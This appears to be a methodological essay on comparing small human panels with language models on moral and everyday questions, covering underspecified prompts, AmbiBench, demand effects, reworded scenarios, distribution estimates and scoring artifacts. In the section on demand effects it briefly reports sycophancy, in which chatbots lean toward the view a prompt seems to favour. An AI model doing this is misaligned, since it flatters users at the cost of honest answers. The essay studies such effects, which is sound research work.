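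Experts can still improve a small panel. A doctor or lawyer asked about the secret may know when the law requires someone to disclose it, and what usually happens afterwards. A philosopher may separate questions that others treat as one, such as whether breaking the promise is wrong and whether the friend was entitled to ask for it. One good answer can be reason enough to change the coding scheme, whatever the other panel members think.

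In Coyne's terms, this makes experts useful as evidence but gives them no authority to speak for the public. Even if nine of ten philosophers would reveal the secret, most people might not, and they might not want a chatbot to advise it. The panel may not represent philosophers in general either. Kilov and colleagues recruited specialists in analytic moral philosophy through their own professional networks and used answers from nine of them. Seven of the nine were men, and none was older than 44.

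In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues compared a model with a single expert, the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3 on Dennett's writings. Dennett and the model then answered the same ten philosophical questions. Readers saw Dennett's answer to each question alongside four from the model and tried to pick out his.

Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51 percent of the time, while people with no background in philosophy were near chance. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) takes the experts' result as a sign that experts will probably soon be unable to identify machine-written text reliably.

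The experts were right 51 percent of the time when choosing from five answers. Under the standard model of such choices, that is equivalent to being right about 77 percent of the time with two answers. This is slightly better than the 71 percent in the study by Aharoni and colleagues, where people chose between two passages.

The result also depends on how the model's answers are chosen. Taking the first four tests what the model usually writes, while picking the four most Dennett-like from 20 would test the best it can do. Either way, the readers' task was to recognise Dennett, so the score doesn't measure how often the model agreed with him. Dennett was also the only human in the comparison, and the model was trained to imitate him, so the results are weak evidence of how philosophers in general compare with models that have had no such training.

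### Five models that write alike

Philosophers trained in the same tradition may give similar answers. Models from different companies may have even more in common, because they learn from much of the same text and their developers train them to be helpful in similar ways. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. The 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

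The researchers measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On this measure, identical answers score 1. For most requests, answers from the same model averaged above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair.

Jiang and colleagues did not report a comparable figure for people. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs came from different requests, and they warn against treating the scores as a baseline. Any two metaphors about time have something in common, and many people would also compare time to a river.

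Kish's formula, used earlier to show how little repeated runs add, also applies to models that resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between two models' answers, five models count as 5/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones. That is about 1.7 when ρ is 0.5 and about 1.2 when ρ is 0.8. If five models all suggest encouraging the friend to confess, and all learned this advice from the same sources, the fifth model's answer adds almost nothing to the first's.

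The similarity scores can't replace ρ, because two answers can share most of their wording and reach opposite verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found a similar pattern in 10,826 Reddit dilemmas. Llama 2 blamed only the poster in 79 percent of them, while PaLM 2 did so in 7 percent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, compared with 0.85 between two runs of GPT-4. But the models' explanations scored higher on a measure of shared vocabulary when compared with each other (0.25 to 0.40) than when compared with those of Reddit users (0.13 to 0.15).

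Some of those models were small, and all are now old, so current models may agree more on verdicts. A researcher with many questions can estimate ρ separately for verdicts and for each coded reason. This isn't possible with a single question, so it is safest to report each model's answer by name instead of counting five models as five votes.

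## Experiments with questions that leave something out

Suppose every respondent in the secret-keeping example has the same values and would keep a secret that could hurt someone's feelings but reveal one that could get someone injured. The question doesn't specify the kind of harm. If seven of the ten people picture hurt feelings and three picture an injury, seven say yes. If the model assumes hurt feelings on every run, it says yes 20 times out of 20. The results are still 70 and 100 percent, but the whole difference now comes from which harm the respondents assumed.

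Missing details matter in moral questions because people's judgements depend on them. As *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* notes, psychologists have found that facts such as how close the people involved are to each other can substantially change what people consider permissible.

### Assume, ask, hedge or guess

A respondent who is asked about the secret can deal with the missing detail in four ways:

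- Assume something and state it: "Assuming nobody could get physically hurt, yes."
- Ask for the detail: "Hurt how?"
- Hedge, by answering for more than one possibility: "Yes if it's about feelings, no if someone could be in danger."
- Guess, by answering "yes" with no sign that anything was missing.

When a question leaves something out, a guess looks the same whether the respondent noticed the gap and made an unstated assumption or didn't notice it at all. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that gaps are easy to miss because nothing in an underspecified request shows what is absent, whereas an ambiguous request contains its competing meanings.

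When a question leaves out information needed to answer it, models mostly guess. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without the person or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the complete questions. Only 27 of these 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the gap, though the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from doing so.

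Sadi and colleagues also found that requests for information are easy to misclassify. Their two raters had both marked many of these replies as wrong answers, so their agreement score did not reveal the mistake. A later check moved 247 replies to the correct category.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found a similar pattern in three research agents, programs that search the web and write long reports. They removed details such as the time period or the technical terms from research questions. The agent showed no sign of noticing in 47 to 97 percent of runs, depending on the agent, the set of questions and what was missing. When agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Their reports in these runs often lost more quality than in runs where they showed no sign of noticing, perhaps because agents notice a gap mainly when it is hard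 to fill.

A model that guesses at what a question leaves out may still be able to recognise that something is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But they requested clarification at most about 5 percent of the time when asked the same questions directly.

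Hedging has two meanings in this literature. Sadi and colleagues counted words such as "might" and "I think", which express doubt but don't identify the missing detail. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a test of chatbots that answer from documents, uses the word for replies that list the possible meanings of a question. When there are only two or three, its model replies give a short answer for each, then ask which one the user meant. The second kind of hedging is more useful for comparing values because it shows how the answer depends on the missing detail.

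People do not always ask for clarification either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied about 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in a Minecraft-like game. The builders often asked about the task, for example whether to repeat a pattern, but almost never about an ambiguous word such as "that". One builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", went ahead without asking and later had to redo much of the work. A model given the same conversation asked whether to mirror the blocks. The models generally asked more than people did about ambiguous words and less about the task.

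Guessing what someone means is often sensible in conversation, because they can correct a mistake. Nobody corrects a questionnaire respondent, so a wrong guess about what the researcher meant stays in the data.

### AmbiBench and the withheld category

An older experiment is a good model of how to give people and models the same gap. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, created a test called AmbiBench, in which respondents sort sentences into two groups, X and Y. Each sentence has two features that could decide the answer:

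| First feature | Second feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal | Indoor or outdoor place | The hiker is in the meadow |
| "He" or "she" | Religious or secular leader | She is in the museum with the rabbi |
| Proper or common noun | Negated or not | Christopher Nolan could not be in the house |

Each of the six features determines the answer in one task. In a typical trial, "The hawk is in the canyon" is labeled X, "The director is in the museum" is labeled Y, and the respondent must label "The hiker is in the meadow". The correct label is Y if X means an animal, but X if it means an outdoor place. An informative instruction names the category. An uninformative one replaces the name with "category withheld", so the trial doesn't give enough information to determine the answer.

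The researchers tested people and models under closely matched conditions. People saw the same text as the models, apart from a short introduction to the task, and typed X or Y into a box instead of clicking on an option. Each person answered only one prompt, because a person could learn from earlier prompts, whereas a model starts each one afresh. This also made the human answers independent, but it meant that 84 people provided only 84 answers, while each model answered 720 prompts with each type of instruction.

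When the instruction named the category, people answered perfectly on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close, and the other models, all from 2022 or earlier, did much worse. When the instruction didn't name the category, people and many of the models scored about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, except that people were right every time on the negation task.

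The 51 people who got the uninformative instruction were spread roughly evenly over the six tasks, so only eight or nine of them did the negation task. Eight people who guessed would all be right only 1 time in 256, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even though it could have happened in any of the six tasks. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people notice negation more than other features.

These people shared an assumption that happened to match the category the researchers had withheld. In the partner task, the proper noun determined the answer, and the two features always point to different letters in the third sentence, so the same assumption would have made every answer wrong. A panel can therefore agree unanimously on an incomplete question without answering the one the researcher had in mind.

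In another experiment, 96 people and the models sorted 20 sentences in a row without being told the category, but were given the correct answer after each one. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out one of the two features and is always right afterwards. This comparison separates unavoidable errors from failures to use the available information. Each sentence after the first has a one-in-two chance of separating the features, so five sentences are enough about 94 percent of the time. Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people, who may have been tired or distracted, but every model fell well short of the oracle.

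Training also affects how a model handles gaps in a question. The researchers further trained davinci, an older GPT-3 model, on just 272 examples with two possible categories. It then did about as well as text-davinci-002 on categories it had not seen in that training. Training it on similar examples with only one possible category did not help.

AmbiBench's sorting tasks have right answers because the researchers chose the category before withholding it. Even an ideal learner given every detail could not calculate the right answer to a value-sensitive question, such as whether to keep a secret.

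### Everyday tasks that name no value

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues looked for values in responses to 30 ordinary tasks, such as choosing a flight, copyediting an email or dividing students into study groups. They didn't ask about values in any of the tasks, but they expected each one to involve a value, such as environmentalism, privacy or diversity. In September 2024, 100 American crowdworkers completed all 30 tasks. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, completed each task 100 times.

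All six models differed significantly from people on 21 of the tasks, and at least one did on every task. But the people also differed from each other. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.14 on the 22 tasks with categorical answers.

One of the tasks was to work out a restaurant bill. A group of friends has finished dinner, the subtotal is $320 and the price with tax is $352. The user wants the grand total with the tip included, and no other text. If r is the tip as a share of the subtotal, the total in dollars is

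352 + 320r

The question gives everything needed to calculate the total except r, the tip rate. People's tips averaged 19.1 percent, which makes the total about $413. GPT-3.5's averaged 9.0 percent, which makes it about $381. Choosing r involves a value judgment because a higher rate costs the friends more and gives the staff more.

But the tip rate r also depends on facts that the question omits, such as the country, the quality of the service and whether the restaurant has already added a service charge. Someone who tips 20 percent in New York might leave nothing in Tokyo even though their values haven't changed. Respondents had to give only the final amount, so the researchers also couldn't tell whether a low total came from a low rate or an arithmetic error.

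A statistically significant difference can also be small. Gemini 1.5 Pro tipped 18.9 percent on average, only 64 cents less than people did on this bill, yet its tips differed significantly from theirs. The test compares the whole spread of tips, not just the averages, and treats a model's 100 runs like 100 people, so it can detect differences that hardly matter.

In another task, the user wants to buy a fruit basket as a gift and can get it from a farmers' market for $50 or a chain supermarket for $45. Seventy-six percent of the people chose the farmers' market. Claude always chose it, while each of the other five models chose it at most 5 percent of the time. This large difference is hard to interpret because the replies were limited to a single letter and so gave no reasons. Some people may have chosen the market to support local growers, and others because they assumed its fruit would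 be fresher, even though the question describes the baskets as about the same.

Only answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ever included requests for missing information, and only occasionally. This is weak evidence about how often models' free-form answers would include such requests, because many of the tasks required a fixed format. The survey form restricted people's answers in a similar way.

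### Choosing what to read

A researcher can also offer respondents more details and see how many they want. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, a Penn State study from November 2026, did this with its 198 students and six models. Each of its four scenarios offered a safe option and a gamble. In one, a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option loses 400 hectares for certain. The gamble loses either nothing or all 600 hectares, and the chance of losing nothing is unknown but plausibly between 10 and 50 percent.

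When a question offers a choice between saving 200 hectares for certain and a gamble that saves either 600 or none, but leaves out the gamble's chance of success, the respondent has to assume one. At 20 percent, the gamble saves 120 hectares on average, fewer than the safe option. At 40 percent, it saves 240, which is more. Two people with the same attitude to risk could therefore make opposite choices because they assumed different chances.

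Before choosing, students could open up to four of seven information cards, which covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who would be affected. None of the cards narrowed the range of 10 to 50 percent. The limit for the models was zero, two, three or four cards, depending on the run.

The researchers tested whether extra information reduces the framing effect, in which people gamble more when a description mentions losses instead of gains. Without cards, every model chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording was about losses. With cards, the gap was smaller in 17 of 18 comparisons. Among students, the gap was 19 points when they had opened at most one card, and there was no clear gap when they had opened more.

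The student results can't show that information reduced the effect, because the students always saw the two scenarios about gains first, and these had different topics from the two about losses. Most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble, so they could have pushed models toward the safe option without making them any less sensitive to the wording.

The procedure also differed. Students opened cards one at a time, deciding after each whether to open another, while a model had to name all its cards before reading any. A student who learned from the worst-case card that the gamble would probably save nobody could therefore stop there or choose the next card with this in mind, but a model couldn't. Students could also make their decision without opening any cards, whereas a model that named none was asked again.

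The models nearly always took as many cards as they could, although the instructions allowed them to take fewer. Students opened all four cards in 44 percent of their decisions and none or one in 41 percent. Reading cards took students time, and they opened all four less often in the last two scenarios (34 percent) than in the first two (54 percent). Students who opened four cards had repeatedly decided to keep reading, whereas the models' choice of four mostly reflected the limit. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* acknowledges that the sizes of the human and model effects are therefore not directly comparable. A future study could match the procedures by showing models one card at a time and letting them stop, or by having students choose all their cards in advance.

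### Did the respondents answer the same question?

When a question leaves out a detail that would change the answer, people and models may fill it in differently and so answer different questions. A researcher should check for this before treating different answers as evidence of different values.

One of the everyday tasks probably fails this test. In it, a native Spanish speaker asks which language to learn next. 56 percent of people chose English, but the models never did, recommending Portuguese or French instead. Arunasalam and colleagues group this task with others about multiculturalism. But the request was in English, so the models' answers would make sense if the user already knew English. The people may have imagined a Spanish speaker who didn't know it. If so, the two groups were advising different users, and the result is weak evidence about their values.

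Two people can also give the same answer while making different assumptions. For example, both might refuse to push the stranger off the footbridge, though only one of them doubts that doing so would stop the trolley.

One remedy is to ask respondents what they assumed, but only after they answer, because a question about the harm could make them think about it for the first time and change their minds. With ten people, this adds only ten short replies to read and code. The bigger problem is that the replies may be unreliable, since people may invent an assumption to justify what they said. When Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category after 20 examples, the models often could not, even though they sorted the sentences well. The question may also be leading. The models that Su and Cardie tested called many clear questions ambiguous, so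 "Was anything missing?" may lead respondents to report gaps that had no effect on their answers. "What kind of secret did you have in mind?" is a better question.

A researcher can ask the question again with the missing detail filled in. If people and models agree about a secret that could hurt feelings and about one that could cause an injury, they probably differed at first because they had assumed different things. If they still differ, that detail does not fully explain the difference. Arunasalam and colleagues tried this with the restaurant bill. When they told the models that the setting was the United States, the tips rose slightly but stayed below 20 percent. When they specified Japan, where tipping is considered rude, the tips fell only slightly. Uncertainty about the country therefore explains little of the gap between models and people.

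Filling in the missing details and comparing answers across versions of the question gives stronger evidence than asking respondents for their assumptions, but it needs more answers. Three missing details with two possible values each make eight versions. If each version needs ten new people, as in AmbiBench's design, the study needs 80 people. Splitting an existing panel of ten between two versions leaves five people for each, and the difference is then significant under Fisher's exact test only if the number of yes answers differs by at least four. The same ten people could answer both versions, but they would see what had changed and might give the answers they think the researcher expects. This is less of a problem for models, which can answer each version in a new conversation.

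Specifying the missing detail also changes what the study measures. People who ask a chatbot for advice often leave things out, and answers to a complete question don't show what advice they would get. A researcher who wants to know this should include the original question alongside the complete versions. To limit the number of versions, the researcher can first ask a few people what they assumed and then specify only the detail on which they differ most. In the question about the secret, that would probably be how badly someone could get hurt.

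## Experiments that change the wording or the instructions

Adding "answer yes or no only" to the question about the secret would change some answers without changing anyone's values. A person or model that would otherwise answer "yes, unless someone is in danger" would have to leave out the condition. Every comparison includes some instructions, and people and models may react to them differently.

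Six kinds of instruction often affect answers:

| Instruction | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "Answer as an American adult" | Respondents predict someone else's judgement instead of giving their own |
| Answer format | A scale from −4 to 4 | Respondents who agree pick different numbers because they use the scale differently |
| Forced choice | "You must choose yes or no" | Undecided respondents look decided |
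| Length limit | "Use no more than 20 words" | Conditions and exceptions disappear |
| Examples | Two other dilemmas with the answers filled in | Respondents copy the style or strictness of the examples |
| Hints | "We are studying loyalty" | Respondents give loyalty more weight |

### What respondents think the researcher wants

A demand effect is a change in answers caused by respondents inferring what the researcher wants. The idea comes from Martin Orne, an American psychiatrist who in 1962 described attempts to find a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to do it. He gave them about 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until the experimenter came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, while they were still adding. In another version, volunteers spent hours following instructions on a card to tear each finished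 sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. Orne concluded that volunteers look for the purpose of an experiment and try to help it succeed, so their behaviour partly reflects their guess about the hypothesis.

People make similar guesses about written instructions. In a small pilot described in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), one student had to say whether sentences were grammatically correct. Nearly all of them were, so the student began to suspect that the researchers wanted something else, and decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement".

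The main experiment in that study tested how faithfully people and models follow instructions. Each person saw a short passage, an instruction and a second sentence. In one case the passage explained that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the second sentence called a female rabbit a buck. The instruction was to say whether the passage and the sentence had lots of words in common. The right answer is yes, but a respondent who ignored the instruction and checked whether the sentence followed from the passage would say no.

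People mostly did what the instruction asked. Two older open models, T0++ and Flan-T5, tended to check whether the sentence followed, regardless of the instruction, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between instructions. All these models are now out of date.

When a complaint about grammatical inflections replaced the instruction, people still checked whether the second sentence followed from the passage, and they got it right 79 percent of the time. The models scored between 67 and 83 percent. Two of the researchers had wrongly assumed in earlier work that people would do badly if an irrelevant remark replaced the instruction. A researcher who tested only the models might have thought this behavior was peculiar to them.

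The same cues can shift a model's answers, and this doesn't require a desire to please. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Chatbots therefore often lean towards the view that a prompt seems to favour, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A model's training data may also include accounts of a famous experiment. If the prompt repeats the original trolley problem, the answer may follow the published results, as a psychology student's might.

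In 2018, the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed a way to measure demand effects that would work for both people and models. The researcher tells half the respondents that most people are expected to keep the secret, and the other half that most are expected to reveal it. Suppose that, depending on the hint, 60 to 80 percent of people's answers are yes, compared with 20 to 100 percent of the model's. An accidental hint in the original question could then explain a large difference between the people's answers and the model's. Ten people are too few to split this way, but the researcher can at least test the model, which costs very little.

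### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of moral scenarios correlated above 0.9 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether the correlation would remain this high after small changes in wording. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. Americans recruited online rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and 374 of them passed the attention check.

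Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained further on data from psychology experiments. The table shows average ratings for four of the scenarios, before and after the change:

| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
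| *Taking a shortcut* → *running* on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Rescuing *an injured kitten from a tree* → *a tree from an injured kitten* | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

Across all 30 scenarios, rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for CENTAUR. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios but only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how similar two texts look instead of what they mean, and that psychologists should not use models as participants.

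Some of the fall in correlation would have happened even if the models had made errors of the same size. People's average ratings of the original scenarios are mostly close to −3 or 3, so a model gets a high correlation just by telling good acts from bad ones. The ratings of the reworded scenarios are mostly between −2 and 2, which makes the same errors more damaging. If σ is the standard deviation of people's average ratings across scenarios and e is the standard deviation of the model's errors, and the errors are unrelated to the ratings, the correlation is

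σ / √(σ² + e²)

With errors of 0.8 points, the correlation is 0.97 when σ is 3 but 0.83 when σ is 1.2, about the σ of the reworded scenarios. The observed correlations fell much further, so the models' errors must also have grown.

The evidence that rewording affects models differently from people is strongest for the two GPT models, whose ratings hardly changed. Llama's and CENTAUR's ratings changed more. For these two models, the correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios was not significantly higher than for people after correction for multiple tests, but a separate regression analysis did find that the changes affected both models differently from people.

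### Were the new scenarios confusing?

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that some of the reworded scenarios made little sense. Besides the tree and the kitten, they quote one about closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in. If people don't understand a scenario, their average rating is a poor standard for judging a model.

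To test this, they recruited 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity. The material included the 60 scenarios from the earlier study and 144 of their own, half of them originals from 2023 and half reworded. Their rewordings changed how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the act was intentional. People rated how moral each scenario was and how confusing it was:

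| Scenarios | Average confusion | Average standard deviation of moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues, original | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Schröder and colleagues, reworded | 2.70 | 1.66 |
| Dillion and colleagues, original | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| Dillion and colleagues, reworded | 1.58 | 1.37 |

People found the reworded scenarios from the earlier study more confusing and disagreed more about them. But if people used the same scale as the models, from 1 ("perfectly clear") to 7 ("extremely confusing"), their average rating of 2.70 is still nearer the clear end.

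Dillion and colleagues then measured how far the ratings of four models, including GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, were from the average human rating. On the scenarios from the earlier study, the models' error was 1.08 points larger for the reworded versions than for the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this difference to 0.63 points, which was still significant. Also adjusting for the spread of people's ratings reduced it to 0.44 points, which was no longer significant.

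Confusion therefore explains about 40 percent of the gap, but the second adjustment is harder to interpret. The 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with no gap or with one as large as before the adjustments. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the loss of significance is weak evidence that the gap has disappeared. People may also disagree about a scenario because their views differ, not because it is badly written. If models do worse on scenarios where views differ, adjusting for disagreement hides a real weakness, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge.

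Their own rewordings are better evidence in the models' favor. The error was only 0.08 points larger for the reworded versions, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.20, and the models' ratings of these versions correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95. This shows that models can follow changes in moral meaning when the text is clear, but not that they notice every small change in a familiar sentence, which the earlier study was designed to test.

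Bad wording can't explain every failure in that study either. The sentences about the prisoners and the marathon are clear, yet GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon in order to win as about the most unethical thing a person can do. It probably responded to the earlier, more familiar story about cheating. The title *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* is still too broad for an experiment with 30 items and four models, none newer than early 2025. The newest model in the reply, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and the analysis of the gap pools it with older models, so neither study provides much evidence about the models of late 2026.

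Before running a small panel, a researcher can ask a few people to rate how confusing each question is, or ask a model to predict those ratings. GPT-5's predictions of which scenarios would confuse people correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-5's confidence in its own moral ratings was unrelated to its errors, and GPT-4o-mini made larger errors when it was more confident.

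### Asking for the spread of answers

Researchers often run a model many times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread among people. Dillion and colleagues compared this method with asking the model directly how people's answers would be distributed. In one version, the model estimated the share of people who would choose each option. In another, it estimated the mean and standard deviation, and the researchers calculated the shares from a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. They also averaged the results of these two methods.

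They measured accuracy with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and model shares for each answer. It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In the secret-keeping example, 70 percent of the human answers and 100 percent of the model's answers are yes, so the distance is 0.30.

On the 144 moral scenarios, GPT-5's distance from people was 0.54 with 500 repeated runs, 0.30 when it estimated the mean and standard deviation, and 0.27 when it estimated the shares. But GPT-5 was asked for its own rating in the repeated runs and for a prediction of people's ratings in the other two cases. A person with firm opinions would also give nearly the same rating 500 times, and might still predict quite well how others would disagree.

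A second test avoids this problem. It used 36 questions about family life from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys large random samples of adults, in this case in 32 countries. Each repeated run told the model to answer as one randomly chosen participant, so every method aimed at the same human distribution. For the pooled answers from all the countries, the distances were:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
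|---|---|---|
| 500 repeated runs | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Simulated people with real demographic profiles | Not tested | 0.37 |
| Estimated mean and standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Estimated shares | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Repeated runs match the human distribution poorly because each one starts afresh. Suppose people's answers to a question with five options split 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. To match them, the model would have to choose the most common answer in only 40 percent of runs. If it chooses that answer every time, each run is a sensible guess about one person, but the runs together are 0.60 away from the human distribution.

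A random panel of ten people would typically differ from the population by about 0.23 on that question, and it would take about 30 people to reduce the difference to 0.13. GPT-4.1's estimated shares were therefore closer to the survey results than a random panel of ten would typically have been. The survey data came out after both models' training had ended, but the models may have learned from the results of the family survey's four earlier rounds.

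The best method also depends on the model. Qwen-3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 moral scenarios, and did better when it estimated the mean and standard deviation. A researcher with a small panel can also use direct estimates by asking people and the model the same question. Ten people can each estimate what percentage of adults would keep the secret, as dynomight's readers did for other puzzles, and the researcher can compare their estimates with the model's. These answers are predictions about other people, so the researcher still needs to ask each respondent separately what they would do themselves.

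### One simulated sample, 252 versions

Each of these choices seems reasonable, so researchers can easily try several and keep whichever gives the best result. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter for "silicon samples", in which a model answers a questionnaire in the role of many different people.

The first experiment simulated 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured how far they believed that people get what they deserve, and the other compared their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. Cummins varied four things:

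- Nine models, four of which had two levels of reasoning effort and five of which had four temperatures, for 28 combinations.
- How much the prompt revealed about each person: nothing, age and gender, or a full demographic profile.
- Whether the model saw all the questions at once, one questionnaire at a time or one question at a time.

This makes 28 × 3 × 3, or 252 versions of the same sample. Among the real people, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. In the 232 versions that gave a usable result, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One version with GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 gave 0.24, almost the same as the human figure. Changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Depending on the settings, a researcher could have reported a strong positive correlation, a negative one or none.

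Eighty-five people are also too few to tell which version was right. When Cummins repeatedly split the real people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while those in the simulated samples typically missed the human correlation by 0.26. By that standard, the average version did about as well as another group of 40 or so people. But chance can't explain most of the variation between versions. With 85 people, a correlation of about 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.1, whereas the correlations from versions run at temperature zero, where answers hardly vary between runs, had a standard deviation of 0.37.

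Picking the version that best matches a small panel does not solve the problem. Cummins chose the best version using half the real people, and it missed their correlation by only 0.003, but it missed the correlation in the other half by 0.38. Anyone who adjusts a prompt until the model agrees with ten people risks the same failure, because the prompt will partly fit whoever happened to be on the panel.

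The second experiment repeated part of a well-known 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 predicted Americans' answers to an election survey. That study measured how strongly each pair of answers, such as church attendance and party, was related in the simulated data and in the real data. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.72. Cummins tried 66 versions on 500 of the respondents, and the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 among the 53 that produced enough answers. The version that did best on the first half of the people had a correlation of 0.88 there and 0.80 on the second half. Choosing the best version worked better than in the first experiment, perhaps because there were more people.

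Settings that work well for one task may work poorly for another, so copying them from a successful paper does not guarantee good results. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full information about each person did best in the election study, but with similar settings it did worse than about three quarters of the versions in the first experiment. Cummins studied simulated people, so the size of these effects may differ when a model gives its own judgement, but researchers who ask for that judgement still have to choose a model, a temperature and a wording.

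### When the scoring creates the difference

Some apparent effects of wording come from how researchers read the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six standard tests, using 12 versions of the instructions for each. On a school science test, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

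These scores came from a common shortcut, in which a program selects the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of letting the model write an answer. When the researchers let the model write its answer and used another model to check whether it was right, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The rankings of four open models under different instructions also became much more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

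The questions in these tests have right answers, so the judge only has to recognise them. For the secret-keeping question, the scorer has to decide whether "I'd stay quiet, but I'd urge her to talk" means yes. A program that looks for the word "yes" would miss this answer, and it might miss more of a model's answers than of people's, or more under one wording than another. Reading a sample of answers from each wording is an easy way to check for this.

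Better scoring does not remove all the sensitivity to instructions. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each test, with one model per test. For 27 percent of the questions, the model was right under some of the 12 sets of instructions and wrong under others. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average score, but they matter a lot to a researcher who has only one question.

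### Identical and equivalent instructions

Giving people and models exactly the same text can leave them with different information or different tasks, so the comparison may be less fair than it seems. Using the same text is still easy to check, and it stops the researcher from adjusting the prompt for one group only.

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked 211 students and four models to rate sentences, some of them sarcastic or full of slang, on questions such as "Is this sarcastic?" In the first study, the models got the same instruction as the students. In the second, the researchers also told the models to use only numbers from 1 to 10 and to justify each rating in one sentence. The models' ratings generally agreed better with the students' under the second prompt.

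The students could see a ten-point scale, so the rule about numbers gave the models information the students already had. This made the tasks more alike, even though the wording differed more. The request for a justification made the tasks less alike, because the students did not have to write one. The researchers added both at once, so we can't tell from the study which one helped. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the second prompt was fairer, since a prompt can raise agreement by including information about what people tend to say.

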